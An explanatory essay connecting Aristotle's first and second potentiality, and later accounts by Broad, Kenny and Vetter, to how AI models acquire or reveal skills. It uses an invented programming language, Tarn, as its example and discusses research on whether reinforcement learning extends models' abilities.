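# Aristotle's two potentialities and the ability of AI systems to acquire abilities

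## What did Aristotle mean by first and second potentiality?

The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC) used the concepts of potentiality and actuality to explain change. Bronze that a sculptor could shape into a statue is potentially a statue, and it is actually one when the sculptor has finished. Aristotle saw that "potentially" covers two different conditions when applied to knowledge and skill. A child who has never seen a letter can learn to read, while a literate adult who is asleep already knows how to read but isn't doing it. Commentators call the child's condition first potentiality and the sleeping adult's second potentiality.

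The distinction matters for AI because AI systems often lack skills they could quickly acquire. Developers can train a system further, a user can give it a manual, and a system with internet access may find the software it needs. Someone who asks what such a system "can do" may mean the skills it has now or those it could soon acquire, and the two answers can differ greatly.

### Three knowers

The main text is *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) II.5, a chapter on perception, where Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be called a knower. Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because human beings are the kind of creature that has knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in the second sense. Someone who is using that knowledge at this moment, knowing "this A", is a knower in the fullest sense. Burnyeat (2002), in *De Anima II 5*, takes "grammar" to mean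 plain literacy, so knowing this A means recognising the letter on the page or shaping one correctly when writing.

An illiterate person is a potential knower because of their "kind or matter", whereas a literate person is one because they can use their knowledge whenever they want, as long as nothing external prevents them.

A person moves from the first of these conditions to the second by learning, which requires instruction and repeated changes from one state to its opposite, as knowledge gradually replaces ignorance. Someone who has learned can then go from having the knowledge to using it, and Aristotle hesitates to call this an alteration at all. He thinks it would be absurd to say that building a house alters the builder, and that "teaching" is the wrong word for whatever prompts a literate person to read.

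| | Has not learned to read | Can read, is asleep | Is reading this A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a potentiality | first potentiality | second potentiality | |
| As an actuality | | first actuality | second actuality, or exercise |

The middle column has two names because the sleeper's literacy is an achievement when one looks back at the child and a mere readiness when one looks forward to the reading. Most of these labels are not Aristotle's. As Burnyeat notes, only "first actuality" occurs in his text, in an earlier chapter that defines the soul. Ancient commentators supplied the rest. De Haas (2018), in *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, suspects that Aristotle may have had reasons to leave the stages unnumbered: some processes could have more steps than the scheme has places for, and it is unclear whether one may then go on to a third or a fourth potentiality. (Modern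 philosophers, C. D. Broad among them, count in the other direction and call an ability to acquire an ability "second-order".)

Aristotle adds another illustration, which fits the distinction less neatly. We might say that a boy may become a general, and say the same of an adult in a different sense. The adult could take up a command, whereas the boy would have to grow up first. But the adult is not already a general who happens not to be commanding. The example shows little more than that the adult is a whole stage nearer to being a general than the boy is.

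Animals don't have to learn to perceive, because they acquire their senses before birth. A newborn with its eyes shut already has the power of sight, just as a literate person who is asleep already has the ability to read. Seeing also differs from using knowledge in what starts it. A person can use knowledge at will, because its objects are in some sense already in the soul, but can see only when there is something to see.

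### Tests for having a power

Aristotle's distinction between first and second potentiality requires that a thing can have a power it is not using. Some of his contemporaries, the Megarians (a school of philosophers from the city of Megara), denied this. They held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a builder who has put down the trowel cannot build. Aristotle replies in *Metaphysics* Θ.3 (Θ is the ninth book) that people acquire the art of building only by learning it, and lose it only through forgetting, some accident or the passage of time. On the Megarian view, the builder loses the art at every break and has it again the moment work resumes. But nothing that happened during the break could count as learning, so the Megarians cannot explain how the builder got the art back.

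Aristotle applies the same argument to the senses. If blindness is the lack of sight when one should by nature have it, then on the Megarian view people go blind many times a day. The view also makes change impossible, because anyone who is sitting cannot stand up and so will sit forever.

I think the builder argument is the best of these because it gives a practical way to recognize second potentiality. Someone who has a skill can stop using it and start again without relearning it, whereas a new apprentice still has to learn it.

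In the same chapter, Aristotle also defines a thing as capable of something if nothing impossible would follow from its actually doing it. This is a weak test because it explains "capable" by "impossible" and, on a loose reading, counts both the child and the sleeper as capable. The conditions he attaches to powers elsewhere in the book are more useful for deciding what a thing is capable of.

In *Metaphysics* Θ.1, Aristotle distinguishes active powers from passive ones. An active power is a source of change in something else and belongs to the agent, as heat belongs to the thing that warms and the art of building belongs to the builder. A passive power is a source of being changed and belongs to whatever undergoes the change. Oily things, for example, can burn, and things that yield in a certain way can break under pressure. A change of this sort requires both powers at once. In teaching,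 the teacher has the active power and the pupil has the passive one, so the child's first potentiality is largely a power to undergo something.

Active powers differ in whether they can produce opposite effects. Heat can only heat, but medical knowledge, Aristotle's example in *Metaphysics* Θ.2, can produce disease as well as health, because whoever understands one understands the other. So when fire meets something combustible, it must burn it, but a doctor who meets a patient need not heal. In *Metaphysics* Θ.5, Aristotle says that desire or will determines which effect the knowledge produces.

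In that chapter, Aristotle also says that a capable thing is capable of something, at some time and in some way. He even writes that an agent has its power when the thing it works on is present and in the right state. Taken literally, this would mean that builders lose their art whenever they run out of bricks, which is uncomfortably close to the Megarian view. Menn, in *The Aim and the Argument of Aristotle's Metaphysics*, reads the condition as part of the power itself, so a builder without bricks still has the power to build given suitable materials. On that reading Θ.5 agrees with Θ.3, and it is hard to see how else they could agree.

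Aristotle holds that the senses are innate, while flute-playing comes by practice and the arts come by learning. People can acquire these latter powers only by exercising them beforehand. The sophists (professional teachers of argument) made a puzzle of this, because someone learning the harp must play the harp, and so must do what they cannot yet do. Aristotle answers in *Metaphysics* Θ.8 that learning is gradual. Whoever is in the middle of becoming something has already become part of it, so the learner must already have some part of the knowledge. Menn describes how the earliest steps might go. The apprentice builds under orders, perhaps with the master's hands guiding theirs, so the building is at first an exercise of the master's art and only later of the apprentice's own.

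Aristotle also holds that a learner needs someone who already has the art, as a musician comes from another musician. Menn raises the objection that this leaves no room for anyone to discover an art, and is not sure how Aristotle would answer it.

The remaining test concerns how close a thing must be to becoming something before it counts as potentially that thing. Aristotle argues in *Metaphysics* Θ.7 that earth is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first turn into bronze. Earth is not potentially a human being either, and even a seed is not, since it must first enter something else and change. Materials are potentially a house when nothing in them prevents it and nothing needs to be added, removed or changed. The builder's decision is then enough to produce the house, if nothing external interferes.

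Menn infers that potentiality is not transitive. Earth is potentially bronze and bronze is potentially a statue, but earth is not potentially a statue. Likewise, a child is potentially literate and a literate person is potentially reading, but the child is not potentially reading. This agrees with Burnyeat's account of the three knowers, which defines each potentiality by the condition it leads to, in the child's case literacy. The boy who may become a general is hard to reconcile with Θ.7, because he still has to grow up and so, by the strict standard, may not be potentially a general at all. Aristotle seems to use the word more broadly in *On the Soul* than in the *Metaphysics*, so the two texts do not combine into a single scale.

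Burnyeat finds the full three-stage scheme in only one place outside *On the Soul*, the discussion in *Physics* VIII.4 of why fire goes up and stones come down. Aristotle says there that a learner passes from one potential state to another, and that someone who has the knowledge exercises it at once unless something prevents them. Water is potentially light because it can turn into air. Air trapped below is potentially light in a different sense, because it is already light and rises as soon as the obstacle is removed. Someone who pulls away a pillar from under a roof is only an accidental cause of the roof's fall. Similarly, removing an obstacle to using a skill is different from giving someone the skill, even if the same performance follows.

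### What kind of change is learning?

Scholars disagree about how learning fits into Aristotle's physics, where an ordinary alteration replaces a quality with its contrary, as when a cold thing becomes warm. Aristotle first describes learning this way, but a few lines later he suggests that it is a special kind of alteration or not one at all. Burnyeat reconciles the passages by describing the same pupil in two ways. As an ignorant person, the pupil loses one state and gains its opposite, but as a potential knower, the pupil loses nothing and develops what was there by nature.

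Bowin (2012), in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, objects that Aristotle takes every change to run between opposed states, so if the start and end of learning are not opposed, learning is not a change at all, not even a special kind of alteration. Bowin looks instead at what the pupil starts with. The contrary of knowledge is false belief, and someone new to a subject has no beliefs about it, so learning it destroys no contrary. Aristotle does say that the learner changes repeatedly from a contrary state, and Bowin has to treat those changes as something that learning involves rather than as learning itself. Bowin (2011), in *Aristotle on Various Types of Alteration in De Anima II 5*, had already argued on other grounds that learning belongs with the acquisition of natural abilities and not with warming and cooling.

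Both scholars hold that people keep their capacity to learn when they gain knowledge. Burnyeat remarks that a person who lost this capacity by learning would have to die, since it is part of human nature.

### A model and an unknown language

In AI, a *model* is a program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Language models take in text and produce text. Developers set the weights by *training* the model, which means running it on many examples and gradually adjusting the weights so that its outputs improve. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model. A *prompt* is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It can contain a question, a set of instructions or a whole book, and reading it doesn't change the weights. A *tool* is something outside the model that it can use, such as a search engine or a calculator. An *agent*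 is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again.

Suppose a company invents a programming language, Tarn, and keeps it entirely out of a model's training data. Someone asks the model to sort a list of names in Tarn without giving it a manual. The model writes something like Python, a common language, with a few odd words in it, and the program does not run. The model cannot program in Tarn, but if it is the kind of thing that can learn to, it is in first potentiality.

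Aristotle could appeal to human nature to identify a learner's kind, but a model has no species. One candidate for its kind is its architecture, the arrangement of calculations before training has set any weights. A network with random weights would need an enormous amount of training before it could get anything from a manual, so it stands to Tarn roughly as earth stands to the statue. The trained model is more like the bronze. It already has part of the knowledge, since it knows loops and variables from other languages. It also has habits from Python that are wrong for Tarn, which is closer to Bowin's false belief than to an empty mind.

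Next, the user pastes the Tarn manual into the prompt, and the model writes a program that works. This state is the hardest to classify. Within the session the model passes the builder's test, since it can turn to another task, come back to Tarn and carry on without new instruction. In a fresh session without the manual it fails again. One could say that it had the art and lost it, since Aristotle allows that an art can be lost through forgetting, or that it never had the art and worked like an apprentice whose hands the master guides. Menn's reading of Θ.5 suggests a third description, that the model has had the power all along to write Tarn when given a manual. But the manual contains the knowledge in question, whereas bricks are the material the builder works on.

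Then the developers fine-tune the model on the manual and on a few thousand Tarn programs. The weights change, and the model can now write Tarn in any session without the manual. When nobody is asking it to, it is in second potentiality, the best fit of the four states. But a literate person reads at will, while a plain language model does nothing until a prompt arrives, so its skill resembles eyesight more than grammar. An agent that chooses its own next step for hours is a closer match for Aristotle's knower. It is also unclear what corresponds to desire. A model that can write correct Tarn can also write faulty Tarn, and the prompt and the rest of its training somehow determine which it produces. Human nature guarantees that the pupil's capacity to learn survives intact, but the model has no such guarantee, since fine-tuning on one subject can damage its performance on others.

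Last, the fine-tuned model exercises its ability when it writes a Tarn program. The model with the manual in its prompt may write an identical program, so nobody could tell from the code alone which model wrote it. To find out, someone would have to remove the manual and ask again.

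## What is a second-order ability?

A second-order ability is an ability to acquire another ability. Aristotle's child in first potentiality has one, and so does an adult who speaks no Georgian but could learn it with a few years of lessons. The modern term raises a question less prominent in Aristotle's examples, of how many steps of learning such an ability can span. The child could become literate, a literate person could learn chemistry from books, and a chemist could make a drug. It isn't obvious whether the child therefore has some kind of ability to make the drug.

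### Broad's hierarchy

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1887–1971) compared a newborn baby with a newborn kitten. Neither can talk, but the baby can acquire the ability to talk and the kitten can't. The comparison comes from the lectures on ethics he gave at Cambridge between 1933 and 1953, which C. Lewy later edited for publication as *Ethics*.

Broad described the difference in terms of dispositions. A disposition is a property that shows only under certain conditions, as sugar is soluble even when dry. A first-order disposition is a disposition to behave in a certain way when the conditions are right, and a second-order disposition is a disposition to acquire a first-order one. These definitions also apply to things without minds. Neither an ordinary iron nail nor a wooden peg picks up pins, but the nail will after someone strokes it with a magnet, so only the nail has a second-order disposition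 to pick up pins.

Dispositions can also be third-order or higher. An adult who can't read has a third-order disposition to test a liquid for acid if they would have to learn to read and then learn the test from a chemistry textbook. But they could also learn the test by working beside a chemist, without learning to read, and by that route the disposition is only second-order. So the order of a disposition depends partly on how the person would acquire the ability, and a higher order doesn't always mean that the ability is harder to acquire.

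Broad calls a disposition "supreme" if it is at the top of such a series. There is no further disposition to acquire or lose it, so a thing has it for as long as the thing exists. Tomas (1951), in *Broad on "Supreme Dispositions"*, notes that by this term Broad sometimes seems to mean the defining characteristics of any substance, and at other times possibly only those of simple substances.

According to Broad, human beings start life mainly with dispositions to acquire dispositions. A newborn can suck and cry, but almost everything an adult does, from talking to driving a car, depends on first-order dispositions that the newborn lacks. Two adults who can do very different things may therefore have started with much the same innate dispositions.

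Broad numbers the orders of ability backwards from the behaviour. Aristotle's commentators start with the learner instead, so their first potentiality is Broad's second-order ability. Broad's numbering has the advantage that someone who discovers an earlier stage can add it without renumbering the later ones.

### Kenny on the mind as a capacity to learn

The philosopher Anthony Kenny built an account of the mind on this idea. When he and several others gave a series of Gifford Lectures, the biologist C. H. Waddington complained that none of the speakers had defined "mind". Kenny replied, in *The Origin of the Soul*, that the mind is the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) calls this capacity a second-order ability and says that the most important ability people acquire through it is the mastery of language. On this definition,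 a baby has a mind before it can say or work out anything, because it can already acquire the abilities it lacks.

The definition depends on a general account of abilities, which Kenny developed in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) and *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989). He distinguishes an ability from its possessor, its exercise and its vehicle. The possessor is whatever has the ability, and the vehicle is the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise it. For example, a car has the ability to slow down when the driver touches the pedal. Slowing down is the exercise of that ability, and the brake mechanism is its vehicle. Unlike the brakes, the ability has no weight or location. In *Abilities, Faculties, Powers, and Dispositions*, a chapter of the 1989 book, Kenny warns against treating a power as a thing in its own right, such as a faint version of its own exercise.

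Philosophers have often tried to do without one of these distinctions. Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous, which puts him close to the Megarians. On Kenny's account, Descartes made a different mistake when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties and so reduced an ability to its vehicle. The same mistake leads people to identify the mind with the brain, which is only the vehicle of the mental abilities that a human being possesses.

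A second-order ability is especially easy to confuse with its vehicle, because people are tempted to look inside the learner for an early form of the skill. A child who could learn Japanese has a brain that makes this possible, but there need not be any Japanese in it. Kenny reports in *To Mind via Syntax* that the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar point about English. Chomsky denied that a child has innate knowledge of English, since the same child could have learned Japanese. He thought the child was born with a "universal grammar", a set of principles that restricts which grammars a child will arrive at from the speech around it.

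Chomsky's favourite example is how English speakers form questions. To turn "The dog in the corner is hungry" into a question, they move the "is" that follows the whole subject phrase to the front. Reversing the order of the words would be mathematically simpler and easier for a computer, but Chomsky held that no known human language works like that. If Martians had such a language, people might still work it out using their mathematical abilities, though with more difficulty than they would have with a human language. So even if a person could learn both languages, they might use different faculties and need very different amounts of effort.

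Kenny doubts that a child *knows* universal grammar. He also doubts that a capacity can have a structure. A thermostat has parts that fit together, but it is hard to see what parts its ability to regulate temperature would have. If he is right, a claim about the structure of a capacity to learn is usually a claim about the structure of its vehicle.

Kenny also distinguished being able to do something from its merely being possible that one does it. In 1951, the logician Georg Henrik von Wright had set aside the question of whether abilities obey the same formal rules as possibility. Kenny (1976) answered in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* that they don't. Whatever actually happens is possible, but a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once without having the ability to hit it. *Scotism*, a paper on free will, quotes a related example from Kenny in which someone who is able to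 hit the board happens to hit the centre, though it doesn't follow that they are able to hit the centre.

Another rule of possibility is that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny's counterexample for abilities is someone drawing from a face-down pack of cards. They can draw a card that is either red or black on request, but they can't draw a red one on request or a black one on request. Being able to do something on request requires control over the result. A beginner's first success may be luck, so it doesn't show that they have acquired the skill.

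### Vetter's joint, extrinsic and iterated potentialities

The philosopher Barbara Vetter uses "potentiality" much more widely in *Potentiality and Possibility* (2010), for any property that concerns what a particular thing can do. The fragility of a vase, a person's irascibility and the ability to read English are all potentialities. The possibility that donkeys talked is a general fact about how the world could have been, whereas the fragility of a vase belongs to the vase. Vetter wants to explain possibility through potentiality, and proposes that every possibility is rooted in a potentiality of some object or objects.

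Several things can have a potentiality together, which Vetter calls a joint potentiality. Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, gives the example of two people who can play a duet, which neither can do alone. Joint potentialities give rise to extrinsic ones, which belong to a single thing but depend on something outside it. A key and a door have a joint potentiality for the key to open the door, so the key has an extrinsic potentiality to open that door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses this potentiality even though the key itself has not changed.

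Learning often depends on joint potentialities in this way. A pupil, a teacher and a violin may jointly have the potentiality for the pupil to become a violinist. If the teacher moves away, the pupil is just as talented but can no longer learn from that teacher. People need others to develop even the most basic human capacities. In *Human Nature*, Hacker (2007) describes human beings as creatures whose nature is to acquire their distinctive capacities as they mature "in a community of like-natured beings".

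An iterated potentiality is a potentiality to have a further potentiality. In *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, Koslicki summarizes two of Vetter's examples. Someone who has never learned the violin has an iterated potentiality to play it if they have the potentiality to acquire the potentiality to play. Liquid water has an iterated potentiality to break, because it can freeze, and ice can break.

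*Possibility*, a handout on Vetter's later book *Potentiality* (2015), gives the formal definition. Write P¹(x, p) for "x has a potentiality for it to be the case that p". Longer chains are then defined step by step:

Pⁿ⁺¹(x, p) = P¹(x, ∃y Pⁿ(y, p))

In words, x has an (n+1)-times iterated potentiality for p if x has a potentiality for there to be something, y, that has an n-times iterated potentiality for p. For the violin learner, p is "she plays the violin", and x and y are both the learner. In this numbering, an ordinary potentiality is "once-iterated", so the learner's is twice-iterated. The three numberings compare as follows.

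| | Cannot play the violin but could learn | Can play but is not playing |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's commentators | first potentiality | second potentiality |
| Broad | second-order disposition | first-order disposition |
| Vetter | twice-iterated potentiality | once-iterated potentiality |

The definition doesn't require x and y to be the same thing. A man with no ear for music might have a potentiality to have a daughter who could play the violin. He would then have an iterated potentiality for his daughter to play, but no second-order ability to play the violin himself. A second-order ability in the ordinary sense is therefore a special case of iterated potentiality, in which the thing that has the potentiality is also the thing that would gain the ability.

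Vetter makes the definition so generous because she uses potentiality to explain possibility. On her account, it is possible that p just in case something has a potentiality for p, iterated any number of times. For example, a space station on Mars is possible because engineers have a potentiality for there to be one. If she allowed only a few iterations, her account would leave many real possibilities unexplained.

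### The problem of triviality

A long enough chain of dispositions to acquire other dispositions seems to give almost anything a disposition to do almost anything. Tomas raised this problem with an example from chemistry. If manufacturers can turn coal tar into silk in n steps, then silk's first-order dispositions are dispositions of order n + 1 in the coal tar. Silk takes dye, so coal tar has a disposition of order n + 1 to take dye as silk does.

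The same reasoning threatens Broad's contrast between the baby and the kitten. A kitten grows up, dies and decays, plants take up some of its atoms, and a pregnant woman eats the plants. If every chain of changes counts, the kitten has a very high-order disposition to talk and differs from the baby only in the order of that disposition.

Broad's supreme dispositions might block this chain. If a kitten's defining characteristics are supreme, the kitten can't lose them and still exist, so whatever ends up talking isn't the kitten. But if only simple substances have supreme dispositions, and those substances are something like atoms, the chain can continue through the kitten's death. How much Broad's hierarchy can exclude therefore depends partly on the answer to Tomas's question about which substances Broad had in mind.

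One could instead require that the same thing exist throughout. This excludes the kitten, and also the tar if it ceases to exist when it becomes silk. The requirement is reasonable for second-order abilities, but it still allows many long chains. A healthy twenty-year-old could become a surgeon, a judge or a speaker of Georgian while remaining the same person. The requirement is also hard to apply to things whose identity is unclear, such as an AI model after a training run that has changed all its weights.

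Aristotle's test in *Metaphysics* Θ.7 is stricter. It requires that nothing be added, removed or changed, so tar is clearly not potentially silk. But the test gives only a yes or no answer. Someone who needs one more lesson to play a tune and someone who has never held a violin both fail it, though a person hiring a violinist for next month would want to tell them apart.

Vetter holds that remote potentialities are real and that it is correct to say tar has one. Potentialities come in degrees, and a very remote one may be too slight to mention. According to the handout on her book, a sentence such as "the bridge can break" is true in a conversation only if the bridge has the potentiality to break and that potentiality is relevant there. Engineers may correctly say that a sound bridge cannot break, although it would under enough force. Likewise, a mover can say that a vase "cannot break" while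 it is safely packed, and that it "can break" when deciding where to put it.

This account relies heavily on relevance and degree because potentialities are so easy to come by. Vetter's logic includes the principle that if something is the case, everything has a potentiality for it to be the case. While a violinist is playing, even the chair she sits on has a potentiality for it to be the case that she is playing. Kenny's darts player shows that abilities don't follow this principle. Iterated potentialities also combine. If a thing can lead in three steps to something that could lead in four more to p, it has a seven-step potentiality for p. One-step potentialities need not combine into another one-step potentiality, so Vetter can agree with Aristotle that earth is not yet potentially a statue in the one-step sense.

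The appeal to degrees faces a difficulty because several things make an ability remote, and they can't all be measured on one scale. One student would almost certainly learn Georgian but would need ten years. Another would probably fail, but would learn it within a year if they succeeded. There seems to be no answer to which student has the greater potentiality to speak Georgian until someone specifies whether speed or likelihood matters more. It is also unclear how the degree of a whole chain should depend on the degrees of its steps. A chain can be much less reliable than any of its steps. If each of five independent steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five is only about 59 percent.

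A more useful response is to state what each step requires, including time and money. Instead of saying that Maria has a potentiality to play the violin, we can say that she could probably play a simple tune after six months of weekly lessons, given a teacher and an instrument. For the tar, we would list the reactions, the other chemicals and the factory. The claim about tar remains true, but it no longer looks like a claim that tar resembles silk. We can also compare two learners' times, expenses and chances of success separately, without first combining them into a single degree of potentiality.

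Such statements also need to specify a time. As Koslicki reports, Vetter points out that a young person can have the potentiality to become a child prodigy and then lose it by growing older. A learner can also lose a second-order ability by using it. Someone who has learned to swim can't learn to swim again unless they first forget how, though they keep their general capacity to learn.

Conditions need checking because they can include the skill in question. Almost anyone can translate a Georgian letter if a Georgian translator sits beside them and dictates the answer, but this shows very little about their own ability. The time and resources needed to acquire an ability are also uncertain when nobody has yet taken the steps. Even so, a stated guess about them is easier to challenge than a bare claim that something "could" acquire the ability.

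### Ability or liability to be changed

The nail that could become magnetic has a second-order disposition, but few people would call this an ability. It is a liability to change when someone brings a magnet near. We can then ask whether a person's capacity to learn is any different.

Philosophers usually hold that an ability must relate an agent to an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts the power to speak French as an ability, because speaking a sentence is an action. It counts the power to understand French as a power of the agent but not an ability, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Another version of the entry distinguishes three senses in which someone "can understand French". They may already have the competence, they may have it only if they take classes, or they may have the opportunity to use it now that they are awake. The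 entry calls the second of these a potentiality.

Whether this potentiality is an ability depends on whether learning is an action. Studying is an action, since a student opens the book, repeats the words and asks for corrections. But coming to know French is a result of studying, and a student can study for years without that result. Perhaps the student has a first-order ability to study and a liability to be changed by studying. In Aristotle's terms, a person who studies without a teacher has both the teacher's active power and the pupil's passive one.

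A baby doesn't study its first language, and it can't decide against learning it, as an adult can decide against taking French. Many philosophers regard such a choice as a mark of agency. *Agency as a Two Way Power* discusses two-way powers, which an agent can exercise in opposite ways, such as by standing up or refraining from standing up at a given moment. By this standard, the baby's capacity for language is more like a capacity to grow than an ability. That is awkward for Kenny, because the mastery of language is his main example of what the mind enables people to acquire. But the dispute is partly about the word "ability", which Kenny uses more broadly than the encyclopedia does, as his example of the car shows, and often replaces with "capacity".

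A learner who studies still differs from material that someone works on. A violinist practising alone hears a wrong note, slows the passage down and repeats it until it sounds right. The violinist chooses what to practise and notices whether it is working. With the nail, the person holding the magnet does all the choosing and noticing. One way to tell the cases apart is to remove the teacher or worker halfway through. The nail stays as it was, but a good student carries on, perhaps more slowly.

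An AI model can be in either position. To teach a model Tarn, the invented programming language, developers could choose Tarn programs, train the model on them and check the results. The model would then be much like the nail, because the developers would supply most of what makes the learning happen. Alternatively, an agent could receive the manual and a program that runs Tarn code. It could write small test programs, read the error messages, work out which of its Python habits were causing trouble and save notes for later. This agent would be much more like the student, because it could carry on without the developers.

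"The system could acquire Tarn" is true in both cases, but it attributes different things to the system, and who has the ability to bring about the learning also differs. When the developers train the model, they and the model jointly have the potentiality for the model to learn Tarn, and the model alone has at most a liability to be changed. The agent with the manual also has an ability to study, although someone must still have provided the manual and a way to run the code.

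## When training gives a model a skill, was it already there?

Training can teach a model a new skill, as fine-tuning on Tarn programs seems to do, or it can remove an obstacle to a skill the model already had. Removing an obstacle is like pulling away the pillar in Aristotle's example, which lets the roof fall but doesn't give it its weight. Researchers call the first kind of training *acquisition* and the second *elicitation*. Before training, a model that would have to learn the skill is in first potentiality, while a model with a hidden skill is in second potentiality. Researchers can't tell the two apart from test scores alone, because training raises a low score to a high one in both cases.

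One could decide whether a skill was already there by the method needed to bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability "latent" if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs training to get it. This distinction is easy to apply, but it counts any ability that needs training as absent, however slight the training. A few minutes of fine-tuning may only get a model to put its answers to mathematics problems where the marking program looks for them, and hardly anyone would say that the model had learned mathematics that way.

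### Ability and trying

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "I could have done otherwise" may mean only that I would have done otherwise if I had so chosen. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to say that a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking words from the model's output probabilities. So a model that solves equations only when prompted to work step by step still counts as able to solve them.

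A model is "trying" to do X, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X. This doesn't require a will or an intention, and a tester can check it by changing the input. Suppose someone asks a model for 5 + 7. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when the 7 becomes an 8 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer every question with "12" gives the right sum, but its answer doesn't change when the 7 becomes an 8. A model that answers 13, and then 14 when the 7 becomes an 8, is probably trying to add and doing it badly.

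The condition about trying excludes successes that have nothing to do with the skill. Without it, a model could get credit for adding when it had only memorised the test, or when the prompt supplied the answer, as the Georgian translator does for the letter-reader.

On this analysis a model is its weights and architecture, so strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a second model, whose abilities may differ from the first one's. Often they don't differ much. For example, developers commonly train models on human ratings to make them refuse certain requests, such as requests for insults. The new model seldom attempts an insult, but when an unusual prompt gets it to try, the insult is as good as before. The training has changed how often the model tries, but not how often its attempts succeed. An ordinary model that has never seen Tarn, by contrast, tries readily but fails. Teaching it Tarn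 makes its attempts succeed more often, which on this analysis means that it gains an ability.

An old objection to Moore applies here too. Someone with a paralysing fear of water might swim perfectly well if they chose to get in, but be unable to choose to. Similarly, developers might train a model so thoroughly that no prompt ever gets it to attempt an insult. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it sounds wrong to say that it can. A possible repair is to require that the model have some output by which it would succeed and that is not too improbable. That seems right to me, but it leaves open how improbable is too improbable, and the largest dispute about training is over that threshold.

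### One success in many attempts

The dispute concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a central method for training models in mathematics and programming. The method starts from a *base model*, which has learned to predict how text continues from a huge body of text. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer a program can check, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so the algorithm has nothing to reward on a problem until the model happens to solve it.

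Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models trained this way can solve anything their base models couldn't. They used a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct, and its score on a benchmark is the share of problems it passes. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

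pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark of two problems shows how a trained model can score higher than its base model at k = 1 but lower at larger k. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 10 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves problem A in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves problem B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
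| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at the seventh attempt. The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but its score never rises above 50 percent, because it fails problem B however many attempts it gets.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, trained models scored higher than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. In another experiment, a trained model's pass@1 on its training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while its pass@256 fell.

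A model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. On the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had found 25 correct answers, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. On a competition benchmark, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its range but doesn't extend that range.

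The measurements are good, but the conclusion depends heavily on what "already within its range" means. Kenny's darts player will eventually hit the bull if given enough darts. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts succeeds in a similar way, and by Kenny's standard it doesn't yet have the ability to solve the problem, because it can't control when it succeeds. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt. A checking program can do that, but then the ability belongs to the model and the checker together. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find a model's limits, not to measure its usefulness, and they accept that even random typing would solve everything given an astronomical number of attempts. They answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

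Claims that training has destroyed an ability need the same care. If the trained model's chance of solving problem B were 0.1 percent instead of zero, it would still fail 50 times in a row about 95 percent of the time. A fall in pass@256 shows that some solutions have become rarer, but the model may still be able to produce them.

*Distillation*, in which developers train a model on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stayed clearly above its base model as k increased. This makes sense because the stronger model's solutions can contain methods the weaker model would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning only marks the model's own answers right or wrong. Still, that feedback can be enough to produce new strategies, as Yue and colleagues point out happened with programs that play Go. They suspect that the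 methods they tested explore too little, so their result doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

### Making a skill from its parts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They invented four small systems of algebra so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6 percent at least one time in eight. On those problems it succeeded about 60 percent of the time.

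Their explanation is that the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If training raises each step to 70 percent, that chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The model could already do each step some of the time, so training made it much better at the whole problem without teaching it any new step.

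Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but in their own example the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91 percent chance in 1,000. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the base model could probably solve the problem all along. The base models' real chances on the 22.6 percent may have been much lower than in the example, but 128 failures can't show that, because they are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3 percent. In such cases, the two groups mostly agree about what the training did but disagree about how many failures prove that an ability is absent.

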